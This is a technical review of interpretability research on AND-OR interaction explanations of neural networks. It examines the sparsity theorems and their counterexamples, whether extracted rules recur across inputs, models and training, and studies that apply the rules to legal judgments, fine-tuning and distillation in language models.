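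The percentages in the first row probably overstate how common a rising average is. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the" or "a", and sentences for which unmasking the ten words raised the score by less than a set amount (1, 2 or 3, depending on the model). The remaining curves all end well above their starting point, so they are more likely to rise all the way.

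In this test, the first condition excluded only one of the 1,023 possible rules, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9 for inputs with ten variables.

In the third row, inputs without a rising average had more salient rules, but still far fewer than 1,023. The conditions are therefore not necessary for sparsity. They can fail even when the score consists of a single rule. If that rule is an AND over three words, the average score is zero with one word present and positive with three, so no value of p satisfies the third condition.

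### Why the three conditions aren't enough

The conditions also do not guarantee sparsity. Suppose a network's score for sky is 1 if at least one of nine blue patches is present and 0 otherwise, and a tenth patch has no effect. The average score is 0.9 with one patch present and 1 with two or more, so it never falls as patches are added, and a p of about 0.15 satisfies the third condition. No rule includes all ten patches, so the first condition holds with M = 9, as in the test on language models.

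An OR over nine patches becomes 511 AND rules, each with an effect of +1 or −1. All rules of the same order have the same sign, so their effects do not cancel. The effects of the 126 rules of order 5 sum to 126, although the average score never exceeds 1. The sums for different orders cancel almost completely.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the exponent δ can be large. But it means a rising average, a small p and limited cancellation within each order aren't enough to conclude that there are few AND rules. Ren and colleagues mention the sky as an exception and attribute it to a violation of the first condition, but that condition may still hold if M is close to n. They suggest treating the OR relationship as a single concept and removing it before counting. Later explanations similarly allow OR rules, so the sky needs one rule.

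It's less clear, though, that the theorem applies when an explanation contains both AND and OR rules. Cheng and colleagues extend it to OR rules by exchanging "present" and "masked". Qin and colleagues apply it separately to the AND part and the OR part of the score. Each part would have to satisfy the conditions, and an optimiser chooses the parts. Ren and colleagues measured the conditions only on the network's whole score, which can rise steadily even if one part falls. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* and Lou and colleagues still used the three conditions in 2026 to support the sparsity of mixtures.

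### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues deal with both types of rule together and reduce the conditions to two. They no longer assume a maximum order. They scale the scores so that the fully masked score is 0 and the intact score is below 1, and write v̄(k) for the average score with k variables present. The first criterion, monotonicity, is that v̄(k) rises with k. The second, smoothness, limits how much the gain from one more variable can change from one step to the next:

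$$\left| \bar v(k+2) - 2\bar v(k+1) + \bar v(k) \right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

The constant C limits how sharply the curve can bend. In the "take it easy" example, unmasking one word after another adds 0.5, 0.67 and 3.83 to the average score. As shares of the total, these gains are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.77. The largest change from one share to the next is 0.63, so C would have to be at least 1.9. If every word added the same amount, C could be zero.

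The bound on the number of salient rules is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\, \epsilon}$$

M meant the maximum order in the earlier theorem. Here, a program calculates M as the smallest possible total of the absolute values of AND and OR order sums that reproduce the average curve to within the tolerance ε. The coefficient η is the total size of the order sums divided by the total strength of all the rules, so it measures cancellation across the whole explanation.

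If the curve is a straight line and the intact score is close to 1, M is about 1. With a tolerance of 0.02, the bound depends on η as follows:

| η | Where the value comes from | Bound if M = 1 | Bound if M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 | mean for language models | 133 | 665 |
| 0.247 | mean for image classifiers | 202 | 1,012 |
| 0.1 | low value | 500 | 2,500 |

With 2,046 possible rules, the bound is useful in the first column of results but rules out nothing in the last entry of the table. The bound is therefore useful only when M is small and η is not much below its average.

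The bound divides by ηε because an explanation whose order sums have a total size of M has a total strength of M/η, so at most M/(ηε) of its rules can have effects above ε. However, M is the smallest possible total. The order sums in an actual explanation may have a larger total, and combining its η with M could then give a number that is too low to be a guaranteed bound.

The evidence that M is small comes from sampling. For each choice of n, C and ε, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 curves that satisfy the two criteria and calculated M for each. They report that the 95th percentile of M is small compared with the number of possible rules. But a computer drew these curves uniformly, and the curves of trained networks may have a different distribution. The 95th percentile also leaves out the 5% of curves with the largest M. To get a number of rules, M has to be multiplied by 133 at the average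 η for language models and a tolerance of 0.02.

The measured value of η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of language model inputs and 86.9% of image classifier inputs. This is good evidence that extreme cancellation is uncommon in these models, but Zhang and colleagues don't derive it from the two criteria. As in the earlier theorem, they need the finished explanation to calculate η.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the two criteria on real models and report that both hold for "the majority of input samples", without giving a percentage in the main text. They expect this because averaging over many masked states removes irregularities. The argument is convincing in the middle of the curve, where ten variables give 252 states to average. It is weaker at the ends, because only ten states have one variable present and only one has all ten. If a network becomes confident only when the last word appears,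 as in the "take it easy" example, the curve bends sharply where there is the least averaging.

The algebra proves that a network with a small M and limited cancellation has few strong rules. Whether a particular network meets these conditions has to be tested, and networks seem to meet them for most of the inputs studied so far.

### Functions that need many rules

Some functions can't be written as a short list of AND rules, however well a network learns them. The clearest example is parity, which depends on whether the number of variables present is odd or even. Suppose the score is +1 for an odd number and −1 for an even number. Two words then have an AND effect of

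$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset) = -1 - 1 - 1 - 1 = -4$$

Normally, the alternating signs in the AND formula make most of the scores cancel. Here the scores alternate in the same way, so they all add up. A rule over k words combines 2^k scores of size 1, which gives

$$I^{\text{and}}_S = (-1)^{k+1}\, 2^k$$

| Order | Number of rules | Effect of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +2 |
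| 2 | 45 | −4 |
| 5 | 252 | +32 |
| 10 | 1 | −1,024 |

All 1,023 rules have effects at least as large as the range of the score. Effects within the same order do not cancel, so η is 1. The explanation is long because the average score goes up and down with every extra word, which violates monotonicity and smoothness.

Parity also shows a problem with measuring salience relative to the largest effect. The largest effect is 1,024, so a threshold of five per cent would be 51.2, and only the 386 rules with six or more words would count as salient. The five-word rules would count as negligible, although each has an effect 16 times the range of the score.

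Ren and colleagues trained a small network to judge the parity of ten binary digits. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training examples, and measured p was around 9.9 to 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. Ren and colleagues regard parity as untypical of classification, because no pattern smaller than the whole input is evidence for the answer. This seems right for most text, but the parity result would be a reason for caution with tasks such as checking a code or following a long chain of negations.

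Even a small dependence on parity can give some rules very large effects. Suppose each of ten words adds 1 to the score, and the score is also 0.05 higher when an odd number of words is present and 0.05 lower otherwise. The average score still rises with every added word, and the curve is nearly straight, with a C of about 0.2. But the ten-word AND rule has an effect of −51.2, about five times the intact score in magnitude. All 1,023 rules have effects of at least 0.2 in magnitude, or 2% of the change in score.

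If the researcher allows an error of 0.05, the alternation disappears and ten single-word rules are enough. So the two criteria don't imply that an exact explanation is short. The tolerance is also necessary, which is why the calculation of M includes it. Small random fluctuations in the scores cause a similar problem.

Ren and colleagues also list periodic functions as an exception. Their example is the sine of the sum of the variables that are present. If each variable adds a quarter of a cycle, the score is 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on as variables appear, and many of the effects grow with order. The two-word rules have effects of −2, the six-word rules 8, and the ten-word rule −32.

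A few rules can still suffice for a periodic function. If each variable adds only a hundredth of a cycle, ten variables cover a tenth of a cycle, where the sine is almost a straight line. The single-word rules then account for nearly all of the change in the output. In general, when every variable adds the same amount, the effects tend to shrink as order increases if each step is less than a sixth of a cycle, and to grow if it is more.

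A more ordinary case is a sharp threshold, such as a network that recognises the sky when at least five of ten patches are blue. This takes 638 AND rules or 386 OR rules, because neither type can express "at least five" directly. The average score never falls, but it jumps from 0 to 1 between four and five patches, so C would have to be at least 10. In networks that add up evidence gradually, the score would rise more smoothly, and they could need far fewer rules.

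### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is designed to favour short lists. But the penalty alone would still leave about 1,000 rules for random scores, so it can't fully explain why the lists are short.

The early test used only AND rules, which avoided mixtures, and the averages were still only about 30 to 50 salient rules. But Ren and colleagues allowed errors of up to 4% of each input's change in score and chose the errors to minimise the same penalty, which could explain some of the sparsity.

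A control experiment would separate these effects. A researcher could shuffle an input's 1,024 scores among the masked states and run the same procedure with the same tolerance and threshold. Shuffling would keep the distribution of the scores but remove their connection to the words. If the original scores gave 50 rules and the shuffled ones gave 900, almost all the sparsity would come from the structure of the network's scores. If the shuffled scores gave only 200, much more of the sparsity would come from the procedure and the distribution of the scores.

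The threshold probably matters less than the tolerance if the effects shrink quickly. Ren and colleagues describe the decline below their threshold as roughly exponential. If each rule were 5% weaker than the last, about 58 rules would exceed 5% of the largest effect, 76 would exceed 2%, and 90 would exceed 1%. They also argue that most of the weak effects are exactly zero, because it would be a strange coincidence for hundreds of scores to cancel almost but not completely. That claim is hard to reconcile with a gradual decline, and the study of legal judgments found otherwise, with about 2,000 weak rules having a larger total strength than the 50 strongest.

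The choice of input variables could have a bigger influence. If a word makes no difference to the score, no AND rule that includes it has any effect. So if only five of the ten chosen words matter, at most 31 AND rules can have non-zero effects, and if six matter, at most 63 can. A network that used every possible combination of those five or six words might therefore average 30 to 50 rules. That looks very sparse compared with the 1,023 possible AND rules for ten words, but not at all sparse compared with 31 or 63. Reporting how many different words appear in the salient rules would help distinguish a network that uses few combinations from one that uses few words.

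Ren and colleagues argue that the choice of variables doesn't affect sparsity. They enlarged the image regions for a classifier of handwritten digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the effects still declined steeply. This supports their claim for the size of the regions, but it doesn't show what happens when there are more of them. The counts for language models in these papers come from about ten words per prompt, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the number of rules grows. A researcher could test this by explaining the same prompts using 8, 10, 12 and 14 words as variables. The theory would look much stronger if each extra word added a few rules than if it nearly doubled the count.

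## Whether the same rules recur across inputs and models

A list of rules can reproduce any set of scores, even random ones, so a rule found on one input may be only a by-product of the arithmetic. A rule that recurs on other inputs or in other networks is more likely to be something the network learned. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) warned that an effect found by their own group's method might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, and tested whether rules recur.

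Recurrence is evidence that a rule isn't due to chance, but the rule may still be a by-product of the type of rule the researcher chose. For example, if a network treats "boring" and "disappointing" as redundant in every film review, an explanation that uses only AND rules will give the pair the same positive correction every time.

### Across inputs

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers. They gave an eyeglasses detector 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, with nine parts of each face labelled by hand: forehead, hair, nose, mouth, chin, both eyes and both cheeks. They tested PointNet on the 100 motorbikes and nine motorbike parts described earlier. For each classifier, they put the 100 salient rules that appeared in the most inputs into a "dictionary". On average, the dictionary contained 83.0% of a face's salient rules and 68.7% of a motorbike's.

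These percentages should be compared with chance. Nine parts form 511 nonempty sets, so there are 1,022 possible AND and OR rules, and 100 rules picked at random would cover about 10% of them. But the dictionary was built and tested on the same inputs, which raises the coverage because some rules look common by luck. Short rules raise it further because there are few of them. The table assumes that each of 50 faces has 40 salient rules drawn at random.

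| Rules drawn from | Possible rules | Coverage, dictionary picked blindly | Coverage, dictionary picked from the same faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| all orders | 1,022 | 10% | 23% |
| orders 1 to 3 | 258 | 39% | 51% |
| orders 1 and 2 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

The result for faces is well above those in the first two rows, so the rules probably recur more than they would by chance. But if nearly all the salient rules had one or two parts, a dictionary of 100 would cover them whatever the network had learned. A fairer test would build the dictionary from half the faces and test it on the other half. It would also replace each rule with a random one of the same order and type, to show how much coverage comes from short rules alone.

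Masking could also produce recurring rules. If PointNet responds to the clump of points that masking leaves at the centre of a motorbike, the same response could appear on all 100 motorbikes.

Li and Zhang designed the dictionary test in 2023 and ran it on tabular data and images of handwritten digits, faces and motorbikes. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 rules usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient rules. Some groups of inputs were narrow. For tic-tac-toe, for example, they used only boards on which X had won along the middle row, which makes the same rules more likely to recur.

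Li and Zhang also checked whether a rule changes the score in the same direction across inputs. If a rule raises the score in eight inputs and lowers it in two, its consistency is 0.8. Average consistency was usually above 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, but rare rules tend to get higher values by chance. A rule that is salient in only one input always gets 1, and a rule with random signs in two inputs averages 0.75. Li and Zhang gave frequent rules more weight, which reduces this problem.

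I find their experiments with corrupted data more persuasive.

One experiment trained small networks to predict which room a phone is in from its Wi-Fi signals, using versions of the dataset with randomly changed labels or added noise. As the corruption increased, the dictionaries covered fewer rules and the rules became less consistent. Exact matching holds for all of these networks, so recurrence provides information about what they learned that exact matching cannot.

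Researchers can test whether the same rules recur across face images because the parts are labelled, which makes "left eye" the same input variable on every face. Words in different sentences don't correspond in this way, so research on language models mostly compares different models on the same prompt.

### Across language models

Li and Zhang also compared pairs of classifiers trained for the same task. For two image networks of the same design, 61% of one network's rules also appeared in the other when Li and Zhang counted every rule with an effect above 5% of the strongest, and 95% did when they counted only rules above 30%. Random lists of the same length overlapped by less than 5%, but they drew on rules of all orders, so this comparison also doesn't account for how few short rules there are.

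In June 2026, Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open language models with up to 14 billion parameters on 20 financial and 20 Wikipedia prompts. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and explained a next token that both ranked highly. They counted a rule as shared if it was salient in both models and its effect had the same sign, even if the size of the effect differed.

Each prediction had 2 to 22 shared rules and 58 to 78 unshared ones, which suggests about 80 rules per model. Two random lists of 80, drawn from 2,046 possible rules, would have about three in common, half of them with the same sign. Two shared rules is about what chance would give, and 22 is far more. But if all the rules had at most three words, chance would give about nine shared rules.

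The shared rules had lower orders and stronger effects than the others, and most of them raised the score. The unshared rules cancelled each other much more. Lou and colleagues measure this with the uncancelled ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\left|\sum_S I_S\right|}{\sum_S |I_S|}$$

The sums cover both AND and OR rules. The ratio is 1 if all effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel out. Lou and colleagues conclude that unshared rules behave like noise.

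Part of the difference comes from the number of rules. If effects have equal sizes and random signs, the ratio averages about 0.10 for 70 rules, 0.25 for ten and 0.50 for two, so a small group looks less noisy than a large one. The choice of token also matters because both models rank it highly. The token's score therefore tends to rise as words appear, and rules that raise it are more likely to be salient in both models. Rules that cancel on the intact prompt may still have large effects when some of its words are masked.

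Lou and colleagues then calculated how much of the score comes from shared rules. They took the absolute value of the shared rules' total effect and divided it by the sum of that value and the absolute value of the unshared rules' total effect. Among the more advanced models, the result was 61% to 77%. This measure can make a small amount of sharing look large because positive and negative effects among the unshared rules cancel out. For example, if the shared effects are all positive and add up to +3, while the unshared effects are +10 and −9, the measure gives 75%, although the shared rules account for only 14% of the total strength when signs are ignored.

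Older models such as BERT-large and RoBERTa-large had less in common with the rest. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models converge on the same rules. But BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict missing words from the words on both sides, not to continue a text, so a test of next-token predictions puts them at a disadvantage. Some of the advanced models are also related. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B by fine-tuning a Llama model.

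Two models with similar outputs will have similar rules, even if they work differently inside. Good language models are trained to predict the same kind of text, so we should expect some agreement. Agreement on prompts with most of the words missing would be more surprising, because neither model saw much text like that in training.

Zhang and colleagues argue that rules may be more fundamental than neurons because rules transfer between models more than individual neurons do. The comparison is uneven because both models receive the same labelled words, but their neurons have no common labels. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found units in different image networks expressing similar concepts.

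### Extracting rules from two networks together

When an explanation mixes AND and OR rules, several lists of rules can have the same penalty, so two networks may appear to differ only because the search chose different lists. Chen and colleagues' restart test on BERT showed that the search can choose different lists even for a single network.

Their solution is to search for both networks' rules at once, with a penalty that favours rules the networks share:

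$$\sum_S \max_i \left|I_S^{(i)}\right| + \alpha \sum_i \sum_S \left|I_S^{(i)}\right|$$

Here i stands for the network, and both parts include AND and OR rules. The first part counts each rule once, according to its largest effect in any network. If one network has a rule with an effect of 2, another can use the same rule with an effect of up to 2 without increasing this part. The second part is the ordinary penalty, multiplied by a number α between 0 and 1. Without the second part, the search could add many redundant rules that don't increase the first.

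The method also assumes that well-trained networks divide their scores between AND and OR rules in similar ways. Each network's split has a shared part and an individual part, and the size of the individual part can't exceed half the average change in score.

Joint extraction favours agreement, as a small example shows. Network A scores 1 when at least one of two words is present. Network B gives 1 point for each word, so it scores 2 when both are present. Network C gives 1 point for the first word and none for the second. All three score 0 when both words are masked.

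Taken on its own, B has the tie described earlier between two sets of rules. One set has a rule for each word, and the other has an OR rule and an AND rule for the pair. Every rule in both sets has an effect of 1.

| B's partner | Partner's rule | First part if B uses single-word rules | First part if B uses OR and AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | OR of the pair | 3 | 2 |
| C | first word | 2 | 3 |

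B's explanation therefore depends on which network B is paired with. It contains two interactions between the words when B is paired with A and none when B is paired with C, even though B hasn't changed and both explanations match its scores exactly. Choosing between equally good lists this way is reasonable for finding what two networks could have in common, but it is a poor measure of how much they actually share. The method can also accept a longer list for one network if that list agrees better with the other's.

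In one example, Chen and colleagues extracted the 50 strongest rules from each of BERT-base and BERT-large for the same sentence. The models shared 25 rules with joint extraction and 16 with separate extraction. Two random lists of 50 would share about one, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the joint penalty. But as the researchers raised α from 0 to 1, the models shared fewer rules, while the sparsity changed little.

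To measure how much agreement the extraction method itself creates, a researcher could extract rules jointly from a normally trained network and one trained on random labels. If these networks still shared 20 of their 50 strongest rules, the 25 shared by the two BERT models would be weak evidence that those models learned the same rules. Using only AND rules would avoid the problem, because a model's outputs determine their effects uniquely.

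Lou and colleagues minimise the penalty for one model at a time, so joint extraction didn't inflate their figures. Zhang and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues' method to compare two pairs of language models in August 2026. They found that rules with one or two words were shared the most, but part of that agreement may come from the method.

### Across training sets

A rule can also recur in a network trained on different examples. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) propose this as a test of whether a rule generalises to data the network hasn't seen. Searching new inputs for every rule would take too long, so they train a second network on the test data. A rule counts as generalisable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign in both.

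Zhang and colleagues applied the test to VGG-16, an image classifier. They trained one network on each half of the training images from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, and calculated how much of the first network's total effect came from rules that the second network shared. This proportion was over 70% for single image parts and 32.75% for rules with six parts. It was higher for positive effects (42.7%) than for negative ones (31.6%).

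Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple rules generalise better. This is plausible, but simple rules are also more likely to match by chance. Suppose an image has ten parts, and eight of them have salient individual effects in each network. If signs were random, a single-part rule from one network would match the other 40% of the time. There are 420 possible six-part rules, and if ten were salient in each network, the chance of a match would be about 1%. With these invented counts, a match rate of 32.75% at order six is a much larger multiple of the chance rate than 70% at order one.

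Long rules are also harder to measure, because they magnify small errors in the scores. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error in the measured effect of a six-part rule is almost six times that for a single-part rule. Two networks could therefore have learned the same six-part rule and still show different measured effects for it.

### During training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) first reported that the mix of short and long rules changes in two phases as a network learns. Ren and colleagues then found the same two phases in image, text and point-cloud networks, and offered a mathematical explanation for them.

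An untrained network has mostly medium-length rules. In the first phase of training, these and the long rules fade, and short rules become dominant. In the second, the network learns progressively longer rules. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss (the average error on each set of data) starts to grow.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained VGG-16 for 256 epochs, or passes through the training data. After eight epochs, most of the effect came from rules with one or two parts, and many of these already generalised. Medium and long rules grew later. These studies rescale the effects at each stage of training, because a network's scores tend to grow as it learns. The results therefore show how the balance between short and long rules changes, and a type of rule can account for a smaller share of the total effect without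 getting weaker.

The timing has led researchers to link long rules to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't help with new ones. Ren and colleagues treat the start of the second phase as the start of overfitting. Another group, He and colleagues, divides the process into three phases instead. In their second phase, the network learns longer rules that generalise less well, but its loss on test data is still falling. In their third phase, the new rules rarely generalise, and the test loss may rise.

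The three-phase account fits overfitting better, because a growing gap does no harm while performance on new data is still improving. He and colleagues also call the learning of non-generalisable rules the "direct cause" of the gap. The matching timing doesn't establish that, since memorising individual examples could produce both long rules and a wider gap. A stronger test would be to discourage long rules during training and check whether the gap shrinks without the network getting worse on new data.

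## What the rules have been used to show about language models

Ordinary tests of a language model check its answers. Researchers have used AND-OR rules to look for problems that these tests can miss, such as a correct answer that depends on the wrong words.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that name the right criminal charge rely on the right facts. It is the final version of *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*. Its first author, Lu Chen, also led the 2024 work on extracting rules from two networks together.

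The study covers two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The researchers took 100 random cases from each of five legal datasets, and two senior legal experts chose ten phrases per case as input variables. Then 16 legal experts and volunteers voted on whether each phrase was relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Relevant phrases directly support the charge, and irrelevant ones give background, such as the time of day. Forbidden phrases are misleading, usually because they describe what somebody else did.

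These labels determine how much of each rule's effect counts as reliable. An AND rule is fully reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. Otherwise, none of its effect is reliable. An OR rule divides its effect equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' shares count. If R is the reliable part of an effect I, the reliable share is

$$s = \frac{\sum_S |R^{\text{and}}_S| + \sum_S |R^{\text{or}}_S|}{\sum_S |I^{\text{and}}_S| + \sum_S |I^{\text{or}}_S|}$$

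The sums cover the salient rules and ignore whether an effect is positive or negative.

In the main example, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites Charlie, causing a slight injury. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. When asked what crime Andy committed, SaulLM correctly answers "Assault". "Chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" are relevant, "morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant, and "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" are forbidden. The annotators mostly agreed, although three of the 16 considered "hit" relevant.

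| Rule | Effect on "Assault" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| {slightly injured} | +0.47 | reliable |
| {bit} | +0.33 | reliable |
| {bit, slightly injured}, OR | +0.10 | reliable |
| {with a shovel} | +0.93 | unreliable |
| {injuring} | +0.19 | unreliable |
| {death} | −1.04 | unreliable |

SaulLM's reliable share over all its salient rules is 41.5%, and BAI-Law's is 44.5%. BAI-Law was given the original Chinese text and correctly output "Intentional Injury". Its rule for "death" has an effect of −0.43. Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tends to memorise sensitive words, such as those for weapons, instead of identifying who did what.

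They report that over half of the effects were unreliable across the datasets. In the cases they show individually, the share of reliable effects ranges from 30.1% to 87.1%. They added distracting phrases to some of these cases, such as calling one defendant "cunning", "deceitful" and "driven by greed". This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it makes the resulting shares a poor estimate of how models treat ordinary case files.

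### What share chance would give

A reliable share below 50% isn't necessarily bad, because 50% isn't a natural benchmark. In Andy's case, an AND rule can be reliable only if it contains at least one relevant phrase and none of the four forbidden ones. The other six phrases form 64 sets, including the empty one, and four of those contain no relevant phrase. That leaves 60 reliable sets out of the 1,023 non-empty sets of all ten phrases, or about 6%.

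Strong rules tend to be short, so it's fairer to compare rules of the same length. For each type of rule, the table gives SaulLM's actual share and the share if all rules of that type were equally strong. The second case is a fight in which Andy punches Bob into a coma, and the third is a street robbery.

| Case | Relevant, irrelevant, forbidden | Single phrases | AND pairs | OR rules | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
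| Axe and shovel | 4, 2, 4 | 40% | 31% | 40% | 41.5% |
| Punch | 4, 6, 0 | 40% | 67% | 40% | 76.9% |
| Robbery | 3, 7, 0 | 30% | 53% | 30% | 81–84% |

SaulLM clearly favours the relevant phrases in the punch and robbery cases. In Andy's case it does little better than chance, which somewhat supports the worry that it confuses the two defendants. But shares from different cases aren't directly comparable, because a case with several forbidden phrases will usually have a lower share, however well the model handles it.

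The share can also depend on whether the search chooses single-phrase rules or pairs when the two tie, even though the model's scores are the same either way. If a relevant phrase and a forbidden phrase each add 1 to the score, two single-phrase rules give a share of 50%. An OR rule and an AND rule for the pair give 25%, because only half of the OR effect is reliable and none of the AND effect is. If the second phrase is irrelevant instead of forbidden, replacing the single-phrase rules with the pair rules raises the share from 50% to 75%.

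### Is "death" a bad reason?

The strongest effect in SaulLM's table is the −1.04 for "death", which counts as unreliable because Bob caused the death. However, an AND-only explanation calculates this effect with the other nine phrases masked. The remaining text says that Andy and Bob both did something to Charlie and that Charlie died, but not what Andy did. A careful lawyer reading only that text would also consider "Assault" a less likely charge for Andy after learning of the death. A model that wrongly attributed the death to Andy would show a negative effect too, so the −1.04 can't distinguish sensible caution from confusion about who caused the death, though the +0.93 for Bob's shovel is harder to defend.

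The names aren't among the ten phrases and are never masked, so even if the model links "bit" to Andy, the explanation shows only {bit}. The rules therefore can't show directly whether the model's output depends on who did what. A better test would be to keep the text the same and ask about Bob instead. If "with a shovel" had the same effect on the assault charge for both defendants, the model's output probably wouldn't depend on who held the shovel.

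Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on occupations by changing the robbery victim's job. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" for a volunteer or a programmer. Anyone could find this serious flaw by swapping the word and reading the answer.

The rules explain the changes in verdict less well. When "a volunteer" replaced "a judge", the effect of the rule {occupation, a day's work, belongings} fell from 0.22 to 0.06, and the researchers cite rules like this as important factors in the changed verdict. For "a programmer", though, the effect was 0.22, the same as for "a judge", and the verdict still changed. The single-phrase effect of "a programmer" on "Robbery" was 0.20, higher than the lawyer's 0.13. This may be because the rules explain only the score for "Robbery", while the verdict also depends on the score for "Not mentioned".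 The reliable share did not reveal the problem, since it stayed between 81% and 84% for all five occupations.

### Cancellation and short rules

The study also measures how much of the total strength cancels out, with AND and OR effects added up separately. Cancellation exceeded 60% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 78%. The exception was SaulLM on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, at 30%. For comparison, 25 AND rules and 25 OR rules of equal strength and random sign would cancel by 84% on average.

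The researchers treat this cancellation as a sign of noise and ambiguity. Some of it probably is noise, but evidence for and against a charge also cancels this way, and a human judge should weigh both.

Short rules accounted for most of the strength. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models guess from a few local words, and that this challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the models had no chance to write out any reasoning. The prompt includes the instruction "Briefly answer the specific charge in one word" and ends with "The specific charge is". This matters especially for the DeepSeek model, whose developer trained it to reason at length before answering.

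A short rule can come from a long computation, even when the model writes out no reasoning. A model could take many steps to establish that Andy bit Charlie and then add the result to its score, and the explanation would still contain the one-phrase rule {bit}. To study written reasoning, a researcher would have to let the model reason again on each masked case, repeat this several times, and measure how often it reaches each charge. All four models are also small by current standards, so the results are limited evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

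### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example prompts with target answers, sometimes improves large language models and sometimes harms them. In May 2026, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* used AND-OR rules to investigate why. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in seven combinations of model and dataset. They went through the training data 30 times and compared the rules at successive points with those before fine-tuning.

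They sorted the rules into three groups. Removed rules were salient before fine-tuning but no longer are, preserved rules have stayed salient, and all other current rules count as newly emerged. Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed rules were mostly long, their effects nearly cancelled out, and almost none appeared in a second model used for comparison. Preserved rules were few and short, and in most cases over half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared in the second model. Later in training, as the gap between training and test loss grew, many long rules emerged whose effects cancelled each other out.

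The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that this useful stage is extremely brief, and that collecting large datasets may therefore add little. But each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000, and the emotion dataset, used in four of the seven combinations, has only about 58,000 comments. On that dataset, the "brief" stage is at least one full pass through the data, and all later training repeats the same examples. The result is a good argument against training 30 times on the same examples, but it doesn't show that new examples would be useless.

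The comparison is also biased against the removed rules, because they come from a model before fine-tuning, while the second model had already been fine-tuned on the same dataset. If fine-tuning removes similar rules from both models, the overlap will be near zero even if the two models originally shared many of them. Comparing both models before fine-tuning would fix this.

Another problem is the definition of "newly emerged". If a rule is present from the start, drops below the threshold at one checkpoint and then returns, it counts as new from then on. This will mostly happen to weak rules, which makes the new group look noisier.

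In a further test, the researchers predicted the correct answer from one group of rules at a time. They added up the group's effects, leaving out the constant, and converted the total from log odds to a probability. Preserved rules gave a lower test loss than removed ones, so the researchers call them the "backbone" of the model's inference. If the removed rules' effects add up to 0, the correct token gets a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preserved rules' effects add up to +3, it gets 95% and a loss of 0.05. The test therefore mostly repeats the earlier finding that the effects of the removed rules cancel out, unlike those of the preserved rules.

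An ordinary test-loss curve also shows when a model begins to overfit, and it takes much less computation. Unlike the curve, the rules describe what changes, but only for the first token of each answer, which in a free-form reply may be just "The". The researchers suggest using the rules to decide when to stop training. To show that this is worthwhile, they would need to find cases where the rules reveal overfitting earlier or more reliably than the test loss does.

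### Knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In July 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by six distillation methods, using students from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families. They used only AND rules, so their explanations have no ties. With 13 words per prompt, each explanation has 8,191 possible rules.

Wang and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all rules are equally strong and close to 1 when a few rules have nearly all the strength. Distilled students had higher coefficients than students that were untrained or had only had supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that distillation works by making the rules sparser, mainly by suppressing long ones. They count rules with five or more words as long. Those make up 87% of all possible rules, so almost any large change in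 overall sparsity has to involve them.

They also compared the strongest tenth of each student's rules with the strongest tenth of its teacher's. Two random lists would overlap by 10%.

| Student | Overlap before distillation | Overlap after, across six methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.8% | 23.1–27.0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 21.5–26.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 21.4% | 21.6–31.6% |

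The overlap usually rises, but not by much. Even in the best case, more than two thirds of the student's strongest rules aren't among the teacher's strongest. The "before" column comes from students with no further training, so some of the increase could come from training on the same instructions as the teacher. Adding the fine-tuned students to this table would show how much of the increase is specific to distillation.

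Across methods, student models whose long rules were sparser and closer to the teacher model's tended to write better answers. The average correlation with answer quality was 0.81 for long rules and 0.34 for short ones. Long AND effects magnify irregularities in the scores, so this could only mean that better students respond more smoothly when words are removed.

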